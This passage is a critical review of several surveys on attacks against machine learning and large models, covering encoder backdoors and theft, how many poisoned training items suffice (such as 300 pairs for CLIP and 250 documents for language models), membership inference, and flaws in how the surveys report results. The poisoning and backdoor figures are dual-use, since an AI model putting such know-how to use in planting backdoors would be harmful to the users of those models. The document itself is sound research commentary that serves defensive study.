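In 2021 Jia and colleagues described backdoors in graph encoders and the theft of encoder parameters as unexplored. CrossBA covered backdoors in graph encoders in 2024. StolenEncoder, which Jia co-wrote, copied image encoders in 2022, but it reproduces an encoder's behaviour rather than its exact weights. Attacks that recover exact weights from large commercial models have so far recovered only the last layer.

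Jia and colleagues also asked for methods of tracing the use of someone's data that come with a formal guarantee, and suggested that people could add marks to their images before posting them. For text, the random numbers that Zhang and colleagues proposed to news publishers now provide such a guarantee. This part of the survey has held up well as a research agenda, but it is out of date as a description of the field.

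The amount of poisoned data an attack needs is usually given as a share of the training data. In their 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues give 0.01% as an example of the "tiny proportion" that is enough to poison an image-and-text model. The figure comes from Carlini and Terzis, who planted 300 pairs among 3 million. A reader who sees only the percentage could assume that an attack on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs, would need 40,000 poisoned pairs, but if the number matters rather than the share, 300 would be enough. For language models, the 250-document experiments of Souly and colleagues showed that the number matters much more, though this doesn't settle the question for CLIP.

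Yang and colleagues write in their 2024 survey that attackers can pollute only a very small part of a large model's training data, and that nobody knows whether so little has any effect. But they cite the CLIP experiments of Carlini and Terzis, in which three planted image-caption pairs could change the label the model gave a photograph.

Yang and colleagues (2026) call membership inference "a significant threat posed by LLMs". This is fair for many fine-tuned models. On pretraining data, however, clean tests have since shown that attacks that need little compute do no better, or only slightly better, than guessing, and even LiRA makes many mistakes. Yang and colleagues discuss attacks on fine-tuning and pretraining data in one paragraph without distinguishing how well they work on each. They also present Min-K% without mentioning the objection to its benchmark that Das and colleagues published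 in 2024.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models*. They cite a finding by Duan and colleagues that very large datasets, combined with only about one pass over the data, greatly weaken membership inference, and they conclude that such attacks cannot effectively target pretrained language models. Their conclusion is closer to the evidence but too strong, because LiRA does better than guessing.

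### How surveys select papers and report results

None of the seven surveys has an introduction that explains how the authors searched for papers or decided which to leave out. Two give a cut-off date. One is the graph survey by Wang and colleagues, and the other is the 2026 survey by Yang and colleagues, who say that they cover literature up to May 2025. (Their introduction nonetheless names GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August.)

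Authors most need to report how they searched when they say that nobody has studied something. If they list the databases, search terms and dates they used, others can repeat the search and check the claim. Otherwise, "unexplored" may only mean that the authors didn't come across the work. Jia and colleagues at least add "to the best of our knowledge" when they say this about graph backdoors. Citing more papers doesn't solve the problem, because readers can't tell what is missing even from the 2026 survey's list of over 1,200 references.

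In their 2024 survey, Yang and colleagues credit the Cont-Steal attack to Shayegani instead of Sha. More seriously, they present a membership attack on image-and-text models as an improvement on EncoderMI without mentioning a possible flaw. The attack's known non-members are data posted after the model's release, so it may have the same problem as WikiMIA.

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what access the attacker had, how many queries or poisoned items the attack took, and what counted as success. The attack tables in the 2024 survey usefully list the stage, the attacker's access, the kind of data and the model attacked, but no success rates. Chen and colleagues list models, datasets and measures, but no values. Their entry for extracting text from GPT-2 gives "Top-n, Temperature, Internet" as the dataset, though these are ways of generating text, and "Perplexity, Small"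 as the measures, which are scores for ranking the outputs. The share of checked outputs that turned out to be memorised text would be more informative.

Wang and Luan do more than the others, listing the assumptions, the abilities the attacker needs, the usual measures of success and the computation required for each of their four directions of attack. They also include tables of experimental results, but two averages in one table are wrong. The table compares how well ten methods of training a chat model keep it safe when it is later fine-tuned on data that is up to 20% harmful. The average harmfulness score for a method called VIguard is printed as 60.20, but the five scores in its row average 52.28. Lower is better, and the baseline, plain supervised fine-tuning, averages 53.24, so the error makes VIguard look clearly worse than the baseline when it did slightly better. The average accuracy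 of a method called KL is printed as 59.08 and should be 85.32.

The same table also seems to combine two experiments. In the first six rows, every accuracy is a multiple of 0.2, as it would be with 500 test items. In the last four, the accuracies fit a test with 872 items. Small differences between the two groups are therefore poor evidence that one method is better than another. Wang and Luan's table supports their own request that researchers report attack budgets, access levels and the costs of defences in a standard way.

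### Should a survey rank the attacks?

Jia and colleagues describe ten problems without saying which is the most dangerous. The problems are hard to rank because the published experiments use different models, data and definitions of success. The ranking would also vary between organizations. A privacy backdoor is a greater threat than model theft to a hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model, but theft may be the greater threat to a company that sells access to a private encoder.

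Rankings can also rest on wrong assumptions. In their 2024 survey, Yang and colleagues write that white-box access is "not realistic" for attacks that use a model's gradients to craft inputs. Yet 26 of the 41 models in their overview are open-source, so anyone can download the weights. A ranking based on that judgement would have put these attacks near the bottom and given users of open models a false sense of safety.

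Unranked lists are less useful to readers with limited time and money. If every attack gets a paragraph of similar length, a poisoned web page that almost anyone could publish looks no more urgent than a membership attack that requires training dozens of models. Lists of defences have the same problem. Wang and Luan rate four of their six kinds of defence as "partially effective", which doesn't help a developer choose what to pay for first.

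Survey authors often have enough information to rank risks by seriousness, at least roughly. Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that attacks on foundation models can take a lot of computation or many paid queries, which may deter attackers. They also cite a finding that most jailbreaks produce only simple harmful sentences, not detailed instructions.

The objections apply mainly to a single ranking for everyone, and much less to sorting attacks for a particular kind of user by the access and resources each attack requires. A provider that returns only text from a private model can rank last any attacks that need the weights, as long as it guards the weight file, but a developer who publishes the weights should rank those attacks near the top.
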